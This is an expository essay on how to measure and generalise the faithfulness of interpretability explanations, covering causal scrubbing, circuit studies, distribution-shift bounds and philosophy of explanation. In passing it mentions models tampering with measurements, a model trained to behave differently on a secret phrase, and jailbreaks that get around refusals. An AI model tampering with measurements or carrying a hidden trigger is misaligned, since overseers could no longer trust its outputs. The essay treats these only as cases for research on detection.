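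The same problem arises in *Causal scrubbing* over whether unimportant activations should all come from one input or from several. The paper's appendix treats these as tests of subtly different hypotheses, with more independent draws giving a stricter test. The researchers don't draw every activation separately, because they want the mixed inputs to keep some of the correlations found in the training data, "though we're not sure exactly which ones matter". The appendix also proves that scrubbing produces the maximum-entropy distribution, which mixes inputs as randomly as possible while giving every step in the interpretation its values in the same proportions as on the dataset. But this guarantee covers only the values in the interpretation. In the altered example, A' (A's counterpart in $I$) receives an ordinary value of $z_2$, but A itself receives (1, 6, 7).

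### Results for a parenthesis checker and for induction

Redwood Research reported its results as the percentage of loss recovered,

$$100\times\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly re-pairing the network's outputs with the labels.

The first network was a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The team already had an informal explanation, in which two attention heads check that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, and a third head checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. They then added claims about where the heads get this information. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss with the added claims about the first two heads, 84% with those about the third head instead, and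 72% with both. More detailed claims allow more swaps, and a single run testing the most detailed hypothesis combined up to 51 inputs.

These percentages make the results look better than the losses do. The network is extremely confident, so shuffling its answers produces a very high baseline loss, much higher than the loss from making the same prediction for every string. At 72% recovered, the loss was 1.22. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, giving every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have produced a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed network's answers could still carry more information than that constant prediction, because overconfidence greatly increases the loss from each mistake, but 72% does not mean that the hypothesis accounts for about three quarters of what the network does. The appendix describes the percentage as "not very meaningful as a fraction".

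The second network was a two-layer language model with attention heads but no MLPs. The behaviour was induction, which means continuing a sequence that has appeared before. If "Harry Potter" occurs early in a text, the model predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry". In the usual account, a first-layer head records at each position which token came before it. A second-layer head attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token there.

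This account recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting the second-layer head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, letting it use more of the first layer's output at the current position, and accounting separately for three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* acknowledges that even the revised hypotheses were neither fully specific nor fully understandable to a person.

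Both induction figures come from a filtered part of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The team listed tokens after which induction often predicts the next token better than a guess based on the last token alone, and kept only prompts that ended in one of them. They measured loss on the actual next token, even where induction gives the wrong answer, because they also wanted to explain when the model does and doesn't use induction. The 86% therefore applies to text where induction is likely to help, and the team did not test the model's behaviour on the rest of OpenWebText.

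### False hypotheses that pass

Redwood Research described several limits of causal scrubbing, including coinciding features. Even if the features coincide on most inputs rather than all, a wrong hypothesis can look nearly right. If the two numbers in the toy example fell on the same side of 3 on 99% of inputs, scrubbing whole inputs under the wrong hypothesis would give A the wrong signal on only about 2% of runs.

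Causal scrubbing cannot test some hypotheses because the dataset has no other input to swap in. The post gives the example of a hypothesis that depends on a particular first name at tokens 12, 45 and 317 of a document and a surname at tokens 13, 46 and 234. Web text probably contains at most one such document. The only input that agrees with it is the document itself, so the algorithm replaces each activation with an identical copy and the model's output cannot change. Hypotheses about continuous quantities have a similar problem, because two inputs may never share exactly the same value and the basic algorithm does not swap values that are merely close. The team had experimented with a version that does, but several conceptual problems remained.

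A hypothesis can also score well because it leaves out something harmful. The IOI circuit includes heads that lower the model's preference for the right name. If a hypothesis treats these heads as unimportant, scrubbing replaces their activations with random ones and performance improves, which can offset the loss of a useful part that the hypothesis also omits. Scrubbing can also improve performance when two errors in the network usually point in the same direction, because drawing them from different inputs makes their sum smaller on average.

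The appendix gives an extreme case in which a model receives a number and is asked for the last bit of the number's hash, which it cannot compute. In easy mode, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" scores 0 in both. The best policy is to guess in easy mode, for an average of 0.5, and to say "I don't know" in hard mode. If the modes are equally common, this policy averages 0.25 overall.

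Suppose the hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the correct bit in hard mode, which is false. Under this hypothesis, scrubbing can swap a hard reference input whose correct bit is 1 for another hard input with correct bit 1, on which the model outputs "I don't know", or for an easy input on which the model guesses 1. Half the time scrubbing picks an easy one, and the answer "1" then earns 10 points on the hard question. The average score in hard mode rises from 0 to 5, while in easy mode it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because half of the guesses turn into "I don't know". Overall the scrubbed model averages 2.625, more than ten times the real model's score. The correct answers on hard questions came from the hypothesis, because its correct bits were used to choose the swaps. A researcher would notice an overshoot of this size in isolation, but inside a larger hypothesis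 it could hide a shortfall somewhere else.

Comparing averages can miss changes in a network's outputs, as a commenter on the appendix showed. Suppose a network has learned $\sin(x)$ and a researcher measures its squared error on data where the label is always 0. If scrubbing turned the output into $\cos(x)$, the average error over full cycles would be unchanged and the hypothesis would recover 100% of the loss. One of the researchers answered that someone who wants to explain why the network computes a sine should score it by its distance from $\sin(x)$. Comparing the outputs on each input would also catch the problem, but the team preferred expected loss because a full comparison would require explaining all the random quirks in the outputs, which can be large even in an untrained network.

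### An adversary who adds detail

As a remedy, the team proposed letting an adversary refine the hypothesis. The adversary adds the claims that would change the scrubbed score most, and a swap is allowed only if it fits both the original hypothesis and the added claims. A large change in the score means that the original hypothesis left out something important. In the hash game, the adversary could add that the model's output depends on the mode. Hard inputs could then swap only with hard inputs, and the score would return from 2.625 to 0.25.

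The *Causal scrubbing* appendix credits much of this idea to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on formal arguments about neural networks, and lists several unsolved problems. The two sides may want to divide the network into incompatible graphs, and nobody had a general way to combine them. The researchers also lacked a good way to reward specific hypotheses or to keep the refined ones understandable. They suspected that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation.

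The adversary can't expose the wrong hypothesis on the toy example's altered dataset. Adding the true feature to that hypothesis forbids no swaps, because the two features divide the dataset in the same way. Adding any further detail forbids only swaps that were already harmless. The adversary would need inputs on which the two numbers fall on different sides of 3.

### Causal abstraction and exact subsets

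Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford developed a related test based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Their test also swaps activations between inputs, but it makes the same swap in the hypothesis and checks that the outputs still agree. Suppose the toy network runs on (5, 1, 7) with A's activation taken from (2, 1, 7). In the correct hypothesis, the first comparison changes from true to false, so the network's answer should change from True to False. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap because it only allows swaps that don't change the values in the hypothesis.

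One way to score a hypothesis in this framework is to find the largest set of inputs on which it is exact, meaning that every swap between members of the set has the predicted effect. On the original toy dataset, where the two numbers are independent, the hypothesis that has them the wrong way round is exact on at most half of the inputs, for example those where both numbers are on the same side of 3. Such a set is more useful than an average for deciding the scope of an explanation, because it identifies inputs for which the explanation can be trusted. But on the altered dataset the same hypothesis is exact on the whole dataset, so with whole inputs this test accepts the wrong hypothesis too.

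*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) showed that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. If every node in a hypothesis carries the entire input, causal scrubbing has no swaps to make and always accepts the hypothesis. But scrubbing treats each path through the network separately, so it can mix more inputs in one run than swaps on the ordinary graph can, which exposes some errors that the causal abstraction test misses.

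### Shlegeris's verdict

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have taken a score of 95% as a sign that an explanation was basically correct, but with much lower scores he could not tell whether the explanation was good enough for practical use or so incomplete that it was worthless.

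In a later review, he still considered the metric the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin". He thought its main contribution was showing that explanations such as the standard account of induction were much less complete than people believed, which helped persuade Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy scale and did not expect anyone to, so measures of faithfulness no longer seemed very important to him. He recommended judging methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with measurements. To explain why few people had adopted causal scrubbing, he pointed out that it is annoying to implement and makes the user's explanations look bad.

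One commenter agreed that the scores were bad but argued that the method had achieved more than claimed, since researchers had used it on many tiny models with decent success. In one case, an existing explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic held up well. In another, researchers used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, asked whether the pessimism extended to unlabelled circuits, such as those ACDC finds, if they were useful for some practical task. Someone replied that Shlegeris probably meant explanations a person can fully understand, which leaves open whether unlabelled circuits are useful.

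Shlegeris's argument is strongest against treating a faithfulness score as a goal in itself. It doesn't solve the problem of choosing inputs, because a practical task also has a test set. A method that detects tampering on one set of examples may miss it on another.

### Sparse-transformer circuits since 2025

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied circuits from models with most weights fixed at zero, and wrote that full confidence in these circuits would ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing. The circuits are not fully faithful by that standard, which requires that activations with the same meaning be interchangeable and that an unimportant activation be replaceable by any value it takes on the pretraining data. To examine the first requirement, the researchers forced each node in a circuit to take only two values, which worked for some tasks and failed for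 others. Early attempts to meet the second proved much harder than mean ablation, so they replaced unimportant activations with their mean instead.

They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. An average activation may put the network in an unusual state, but such states should damage performance far more often than they improve it. They also deleted the circuits from the full models and found that performance collapsed.

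Their broad average has an advantage over patching between paired prompts, which misses whatever the two prompts share. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching therefore misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, but a circuit tested with the broad average has to include it.

One of these imperfect circuits also helped predict the model's errors. The circuit sets the number of closing brackets for a Python list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat list as if it were nested, and that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Both predictions held for the full model, and the long lists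 also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability. Evidently, an explanation that falls short of causal scrubbing's standard can still predict failures on inputs unlike those used to find it.

Other circuits extracted in nearly the same way make badly wrong predictions. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Jacob Drori replicated the work on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori invented a nonsense task in which a sentence about a boy had to continue with "is" and a sentence about a girl with "when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned this task. Some nodes in other circuits responded to different things before and after pruning. Drori mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but suspects that mean ablation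 would have been more faithful. These results therefore don't directly refute the case that Gao and colleagues make for mean ablation.

In a comment on the post, a researcher who had seen similar failures suggested using an adversary similar to Redwood's. It would choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, rather than ablating all of them, to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit could then no longer rely on one convenient combination of ablations. The adversary would have to make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit noise in single examples to make even a faithful circuit fail.

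A different response is to test smaller claims on more inputs. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) examines whether people can understand single weights across the full training distribution, because a component may behave differently on a task's prompts than on other inputs.

Drori also found coinciding features in practice. In a simplified version of the IOI task, the model had to complete prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two names always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The original model was right 89% of the time on such prompts and 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Drori ran the pruning procedure 100 times and kept the 77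 circuits with low loss. On same-gender prompts, many of them gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero, because they used only the rule based on the second name. Causal scrubbing on the opposite-gender prompts would also fail to separate the two rules if each prompt were a single node. If the names were separate nodes, it would create same-gender pairs, for which the two rules give different answers.

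## What a score on one distribution implies about another

Suppose an explanation closely matches a network on web text, and someone wants to rely on it for a chatbot's conversations. Their reasoning has three steps.

1. The explanation matches the network on the evaluation distribution, with a small average error.
2. The target distribution is related to the evaluation distribution in a way that preserves the match.
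3. So the explanation matches the network on the target distribution, perhaps with a somewhat larger error.

A faithfulness experiment supports only line 1. Scoring a thousand times as many web pages would estimate the average error on web pages more precisely but add no support for line 2. The conclusion about chatbots depends on line 2, which papers often leave out. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported, and one common pattern was stating a finding from a single distribution as if it held more widely. This was a pilot study, and the count depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal claims, which the papers' writers may not have intended.

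### Coverage

The most modest version of line 2 is that the evaluation inputs cover the target inputs. Let $e(x)\ge 0$ be the error on input $x$, meaning the distance between the altered network's output and the original's. The density ratio $w(x)=p_{\text{tgt}}(x)/p_{\text{eval}}(x)$ is how many times more likely $x$ is under the target distribution than under the evaluation distribution. If it never exceeds some number $M$, then

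$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tgt}}[e]=\sum_x p_{\text{tgt}}(x)\,e(x)=\sum_x p_{\text{eval}}(x)\,w(x)\,e(x)$$
$$\le M\sum_x p_{\text{eval}}(x)\,e(x)=M\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{eval}}[e].$$

With $M=50$, a measured error of 0.1% allows an error of up to 5% on the target distribution. An explanation reaches this limit if it is perfect except on questions about medication doses, where it is completely wrong, and these questions make up 0.1% of the evaluation inputs and 5% of the target inputs.

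The identity in the first line is standard in statistics, and *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits its use for this purpose to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. It is usually applied under covariate shift, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines as a change in the inputs while the distribution of outputs for a given input stays the same. This is a strong assumption for a medical test, since the same symptoms may point to different diseases in two hospitals, but it holds almost automatically for a network with fixed weights, because the network computes the same thing on $x$ whichever distribution $x$ came from.

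The altered network's output on $x$ also depends on the replacement activations, so $e(x)$ stays the same only if they do. In the IOI test as designed, a sentence from outside the 15 templates has no ABC average to supply these activations, so its error is undefined and can't be bounded. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using an average over all pretraining data.

The bound also doesn't apply to a score that lets errors cancel. Suppose a circuit's logit difference is too high by 2 on half of the prompts and too low by 2 on the other half. The average discrepancy is zero, so multiplying it by any $M$ gives a bound of zero. But a target distribution made up of only the first half has an average discrepancy of 2, even though its density ratio never exceeds 2. The IOI circuit's 87% is a score of this kind, so multiplying the missing 13% by $M$ doesn't give a limit for other sentences.

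Even where the bound applies, a usable $M$ is hard to obtain. If the evaluation set uses 15 templates equally often, and the target differs only in how often it uses each one, $M$ is at most 15. For free text the ratio is much larger, because it multiplies along the sequence. If each token of a 100-token passage is 1.1 times as likely under the target, given the tokens before it, the whole passage is about 13,800 times as likely. A researcher can avoid this by grouping inputs into broad classes and comparing how common the classes are, but then has to assume that the average error within each class is the same under both distributions, which is itself a claim about transfer between them.

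A different bound uses the total-variation distance $d$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. For errors between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tgt}}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{eval}}[e]=\sum_x\big(p_{\text{tgt}}(x)-p_{\text{eval}}(x)\big)e(x)\le\sum_{p_{\text{tgt}}>p_{\text{eval}}}\big(p_{\text{tgt}}(x)-p_{\text{eval}}(x)\big)=d.$$

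This copes with inputs that are new but rare. Suppose some trigger phrase never occurs under the evaluation distribution and occurs in 0.5% of target inputs, with everything else in the same proportions. The density ratio is infinite on those inputs, so the first bound gives nothing. Total variation gives a limit of 0.1% plus 0.5%, or 0.6%. (It needs an error with a ceiling. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has none, so a few new inputs could raise its average without limit.)

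If the trigger occurs in 60% of target inputs, the total variation bound on the error is 60.1%, and an explanation that was wrong on every triggered input would come very close to it. A better derivation could not tighten this bound, because the error was measured only on inputs without the trigger. The trigger may still occur under the evaluation distribution, since its true rate could be about 0.03% even if a sample of 10,000 random prompts contains none. The density ratio would then be 2,000 and the resulting bound 200%, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 100%.

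Researchers who know the density ratio can also estimate the target error directly, without the bounds, by weighting each measured error by $w(x)$. This works when the weights are fairly even. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes how, when they are uneven, a few samples dominate the average and the effective sample size collapses. For example, if 990 of 1,000 prompts have a weight of 0.5 and the other ten have a weight of 50.5, the ten account for just over half of the total weight. By the usual formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the effective sample size is about 39 evenly weighted prompts.

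Knowing the density ratio is a strong assumption. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation*, much of the theory assumes that the ratio is bounded or known exactly, but it can be unbounded in ordinary cases, such as two bell curves with the same width and different centres. Newer work extends to unbounded ratios, but in the simulations of *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), an estimator fitted without correction could beat corrected ones even when the true ratio was known. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that when the evaluation distribution gives some target inputs zero probability, more data may not lead to the right estimate of the target error without further assumptions.

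### The same parts doing the same job

These bounds don't restrict what the network does on unfamiliar inputs. But most people who study mechanisms think they have found the parts responsible for a behaviour, and expect those parts to do the same job on new inputs.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes several senses in which circuits in different models can be the same, such as having the same function, the same position, or the same relations to other components. Positions are fixed within one network, so what remains uncertain on new inputs is whether a head still has its function and still gets its information from the same places. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work in which an algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model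 sizes while the components that carried it out changed. A claim about the algorithm may therefore extend to new inputs even when a list of heads does not.

For the mechanism to be the same on both distributions, components outside the circuit must also not begin to affect the answer on target inputs. A head outside the circuit may have the same output on every evaluation prompt, so that freezing it at its average has no effect, but vary on target inputs in a way that changes the answer. The explanation would then fail on those inputs even if every head in the circuit still did exactly what the explanation describes.

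If researchers repeat their interventions on target inputs and find the parts doing the same job, they have measured faithfulness on the target distribution and no longer need the argument. If they test only elsewhere, they have to extrapolate, and that extrapolation has the same three lines as the original argument, with "the parts do this job" in place of "the explanation matches the network". For example, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token and found their behaviour remarkably consistent across ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. This is evidence for line 2 if the target is another English story. For Python code it is only a reason for optimism, mostly because the job is so simple that it is hard to see why code would change it.

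Talking about mechanisms is still useful because it breaks one large assumption into smaller ones that may be easier to check. For example, we can record where a head attends on chat transcripts with an ordinary run of the model, without patching. Trott says the attention pattern is necessary for these heads' proposed function but doesn't establish it. If the pattern disappears on the transcripts, that counts against the explanation, and we can learn this without building a new set of paired prompts.

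Interventions are stronger evidence, but their results also depend on the inputs. Hu and colleagues point out that the same effect can fit different accounts of what a component does, because the effect reflects both the component's role and how the rest of the system responds to losing it. In the paper's biological parallel, briefly silencing one of a zebra finch's song regions disrupts its singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. Compensation like that of the backup name movers varies in strength from one input to another. An ablation that has little effect on new inputs could therefore mean that the head no longer plays the same role there, or that its backups compensate more fully.

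Joshi and colleagues want researchers to borrow transportability theory from causal inference. The theory gives conditions under which a causal effect measured in one population holds in another. For example, if replacing the activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, the experiment supports a claim about refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the finding extends to novel jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Transportability theory would make the missing assumption explicit, but researchers would still have to specify which mechanisms stay the same. The paper lists as an open question whether the theory's criteria can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will generalise to.

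Judging methods by practical tasks, as Shlegeris recommended, also requires line 2. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a task matters beyond that task's inputs only if it rules out internal explanations that would solve the task but fail on the real goal.

### Simplicity

If several explanations fit the evaluation data equally well, the simplest is the natural choice, and many people would also expect it to hold on other inputs. A short explanation seems more likely to describe something real than one that needs a special clause for each kind of prompt, which looks tailored to the data. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical paper about mechanistic interpretability, presents a version of this idea in which good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in the data.

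The classic difficulty is Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* explains it, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future time $t$ and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses imply different colors for the first emerald that someone examines after $t$.

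One grue-like explanation of GPT-2 small is that its name mover heads copy the name that occurs once if the sentence comes from the 15 templates, and copy the repeated name otherwise. Every prompt in the IOI dataset fits this explanation as well as it fits the one Wang and colleagues gave. The grue-like explanation is longer and mentions the dataset, just as "grue" mentions a time, but Goodman argued that objections of this kind depend on the language. Define "bleen" as blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and bleen otherwise", and would find "green" contrived.

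Interpretability researchers have a partial reply to the grue problem that isn't available for emeralds, because they can judge how simple a rule is by what the network needs to implement it. To treat template sentences differently, GPT-2 small would need components that recognise them, and ordinary training did not reward using weights for that. This is a decent argument against the grue-like hypothesis that the name movers behave differently on template sentences. It fails for a model trained to behave differently when a secret phrase appears. A correct explanation of that model needs an extra clause about the phrase, and a search for the simplest explanation on ordinary text will leave it out.

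The relevant simplicity is simplicity for the network, which can differ from simplicity in English. For Gao and colleagues' bracket-closing circuit, "the model counts the open brackets" is shorter than the true explanation and fits short lists well. The true explanation, in which the circuit takes an average, is longer in English but describes something an attention head does naturally. It predicted the model's errors on very long lists, where the counting explanation would have predicted success.

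Simplicity is a less reliable tie-breaker on a narrow dataset, because a short explanation can fit the dataset's accidental regularities. If every IOI prompt had the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the rule "output the fourth word" would fit perfectly and would be shorter than any rule about names that occur once. Choosing the simplest explanation would then select a rule that fails when a prompt opens with an extra word such as "Yesterday". Simplicity is a reasonable tie-breaker when the evaluation inputs vary in most of the ways that the target inputs do.

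Goodman proposed that people prefer "green" because they have used it in many past predictions, which makes it better "entrenched", rather than because of its brevity. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as an account of how people choose their predicates, which doesn't guarantee that the choice will turn out well. Entrenchment is also awkward guidance for interpretability, because the entrenched words are human ones, such as "name" and "politeness", and Joshi and colleagues warn against projecting human concepts onto a model whose structure may need new words.

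### False, or true within limits

If an explanation matches the network on the evaluation inputs but fails on others, it may have been false all along, or it may be true only for a limited range of inputs.

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, makes the best case for "limited". Philosophers had often held that explanations must cite laws, and that laws have no exceptions. Woodward quotes Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey, who hold that a single counterexample shows a proposed law to be false. He objects that even physics does not meet this standard. The ideal gas law breaks down at high pressures and Maxwell's equations fail at quantum scales, yet scientists use both to explain things, and used Maxwell's equations long before anyone knew where they failed.

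In Woodward's view, a generalisation explains if it is invariant, meaning that it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the quantities it relates. He calls the set of changes under which it holds its domain of invariance. He takes an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, the relation between the position of a car's gas pedal and its top speed on a flat, dry road. The relation would break down with a hill, a headwind or a dirty spark plug, so it gives only a shallow explanation of the car's speed. But on that road, pressing the pedal further makes the car go faster by the amount the relation predicts. Hitchcock and Woodward say much the same of an equation that relates a plant's height to its water and fertiliser.

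Woodward separates this from scope, the number of different kinds of systems that a generalisation describes. (The scope that researchers would measure for an explanation of a network is closer to his domain of invariance.) A law for one unusual type of spring has tiny scope but can still hold over a wide range of stretching. Similarly, a circuit in GPT-2 small applies to only one model but may be an excellent explanation of that model.

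On this view, an explanation that holds only on IOI sentences is a modest success, and adding "on IOI sentences" to the explanation would not improve it. Woodward considers adding "above the Planck length" to the equations of general relativity, which physicists expect to fail at smaller distances. The addition removes the exceptions but does not help explain why the sun bends starlight. A theory that covers both scales would be a real advance, as the averaging account of bracket-closing covers both short and long lists.

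The case against limiting an explanation to a range of inputs is stronger for neural networks than for gases. A network's weights are the same on every input, so a description of what an attention head computes describes one fixed function. If a head described as moving names also moves dates and prices in other texts, then "moves names" was a poor description even on the original sentences, where the head was doing something more general that happened to involve names. Answering each counterexample by shrinking the claimed range also gives up falsifiability, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes part of the definition of the field. And explanations that hold on a small range are easy to find, as Drori's circuit for a nonsense task showed.

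Woodward's account can answer this better than its tolerance of exceptions suggests, because it rejects some generalisations that hold without exception on the available data. When air pressure falls, a barometer's reading falls and a storm follows. The reading predicts storms regardless of the season or the stock market, but nailing the needle at a low reading does not cause a storm. A proper intervention on the reading must be uncorrelated with other causes of storms, whereas ordinary changes in the reading are always correlated with air pressure. The relation therefore cannot explain storms over any range, however well it predicts them.

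An explanation of a network is likewise limited, rather than false, if it correctly predicts the effects of changing one thing at a time from inputs within its range and fails only outside that range. It is false if it fits because two things always change together on the evaluation inputs, as with the hypothesis that swapped the two comparisons in the toy network. Whether an explanation is limited or false also depends on what it claims. For example, "the model closes as many brackets as are open" is a claim about outputs, and is true within a limited range. But "the model counts brackets", as a claim about the mechanism, is false even on short lists, where the model gets the right number by averaging.

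In Woodward's view, someone deciding whether to rely on an explanation doesn't need to know exactly where it stops holding, but does need to know that the case at hand lies inside its range, which is line 2 applied to a single case. Scientists can sometimes learn this from a theory, but Woodward thinks they more often find out by trying the explanation. For example, Mendel's law gives each of a parent's two copies of a gene an even chance of being passed on, but L. C. Dunn discovered a gene variant in house mice that violates it. He could not have predicted this from the law itself. Dunn wrote that direct evidence and "success in application" generally justify the assumption of even chances, but biologists still have to check it in particular populations.

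## Explanations that change or fail when the dataset changes

Interpretability researchers have taken explanations that fitted one set of cases and tested them on another, as Dunn's colleagues did for mice. Some explanations failed, and others needed only a small addition. In a few studies, the mechanism carried over well enough that researchers could use it to predict the network's errors.

### Labels based on the most activating examples

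An early example of this problem involved labels for single neurons. BERT is a language model from 2018 that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences through it from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and online novels. They read the ten sentences in a collection that most activated a given neuron in the last layer, a common way to guess what a neuron represents.

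On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles, since the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. With the network unchanged, the neuron's top sentences in the question-answering passages described historical events and began with a date, and those in the novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across the four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

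Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets. Random directions in the 768-dimensional space scored 82%, so the result for neurons is not good evidence that they are meaningful units. The paper attributes the effect mainly to two properties of the data and the model. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest sentences in each are about different things.

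The researchers checked whether particular words become steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rises. About 27% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend in the novels, and 23% did in the question-answering passages. About 6% showed a trend in the same direction in both, compared with about 3% expected if the trends were unrelated. So neurons have some meaning that holds in both collections, but most of the trends held in only one.

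Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should give cleaner units than neurons, but the choice of dataset still matters when researchers search for a feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent "answerability", meaning whether the model has what it needs to answer a question. They used Google's Gemma 2 and public SAEs with about 131,000 features. They picked the features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the raw activations.

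On SQuAD, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%. The researchers then tried both on four other datasets, with these results at layer 31:

- On equations that may lack the value of a variable, the probe and several features did well.
- On IDK, another set of questions about passages, a few features matched the probe.
- On yes/no questions about passages, the features did badly.
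- On questions about the age of a person who may or may not be famous, the probe did badly and a few features did considerably better.

Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it didn't beat the best single feature.

At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found good SAE features for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but these were not the features that the search on SQuAD had selected. The label "answerability" would be too broad for a SQuAD feature, which may represent something closer to "the passage contains the answer", a concept that doesn't apply to equations.

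### Simplified models on unfamiliar brackets

A label allows only loose predictions about new inputs, but a simplified version of the network gives exact ones because it can run on any input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of this second kind in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets nested at most ten deep. There were 20 bracket types, and the model had to close each bracket with one of the same type.

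One test set reused patterns of opening and closing from the training data with different bracket types, so a model trained on `([])` might be tested on `{()}`. Other test sets had new patterns or deeper nesting. The original models were almost perfect on the new patterns and about 75% accurate on the deeper strings.

To close a bracket, the attention head in the second layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open by comparing two kinds of vectors, called keys and queries. Researchers often simplify such vectors by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues computed these directions from 1,000 training strings, kept four, and ran the network with the simplified vectors. Its predictions matched the original network's nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns but often differed on new ones, which the original still got right. This kind of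 simplification discards directions along which the vectors vary little on the training strings, but the network may need those directions for other strings.

Their other simplification, which used no data, made the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original except on more deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate. That is also a failure of faithfulness, since someone who relied on the simplified model would have expected the real one to handle deep nesting better than it does.

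Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models they trained on Java functions and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps seemed larger when a prediction depended on one precise piece of context, as in choosing which bracket to close, than when many nearby clues supported it.

### Circuits rediscovered on resampled and reworded prompts

Researchers can also repeat a circuit search on new prompts and compare the resulting circuits. They usually use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges the two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index falls quickly as the overlap shrinks. For example, two circuits with 100 edges each that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33.

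Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, which should come with a margin of error. They tested EAP-IG and related methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with a billion parameters, using three tasks: IOI, choosing a later year, and subject–verb agreement. They bootstrapped 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, then searched for a circuit on each. The average Jaccard index between these circuits was 0.561, compared with 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

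In this work, paraphrasing changed circuits less on average than redrawing the same prompts did, but later papers cite the work as evidence that paraphrasing changes circuits dramatically. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts.

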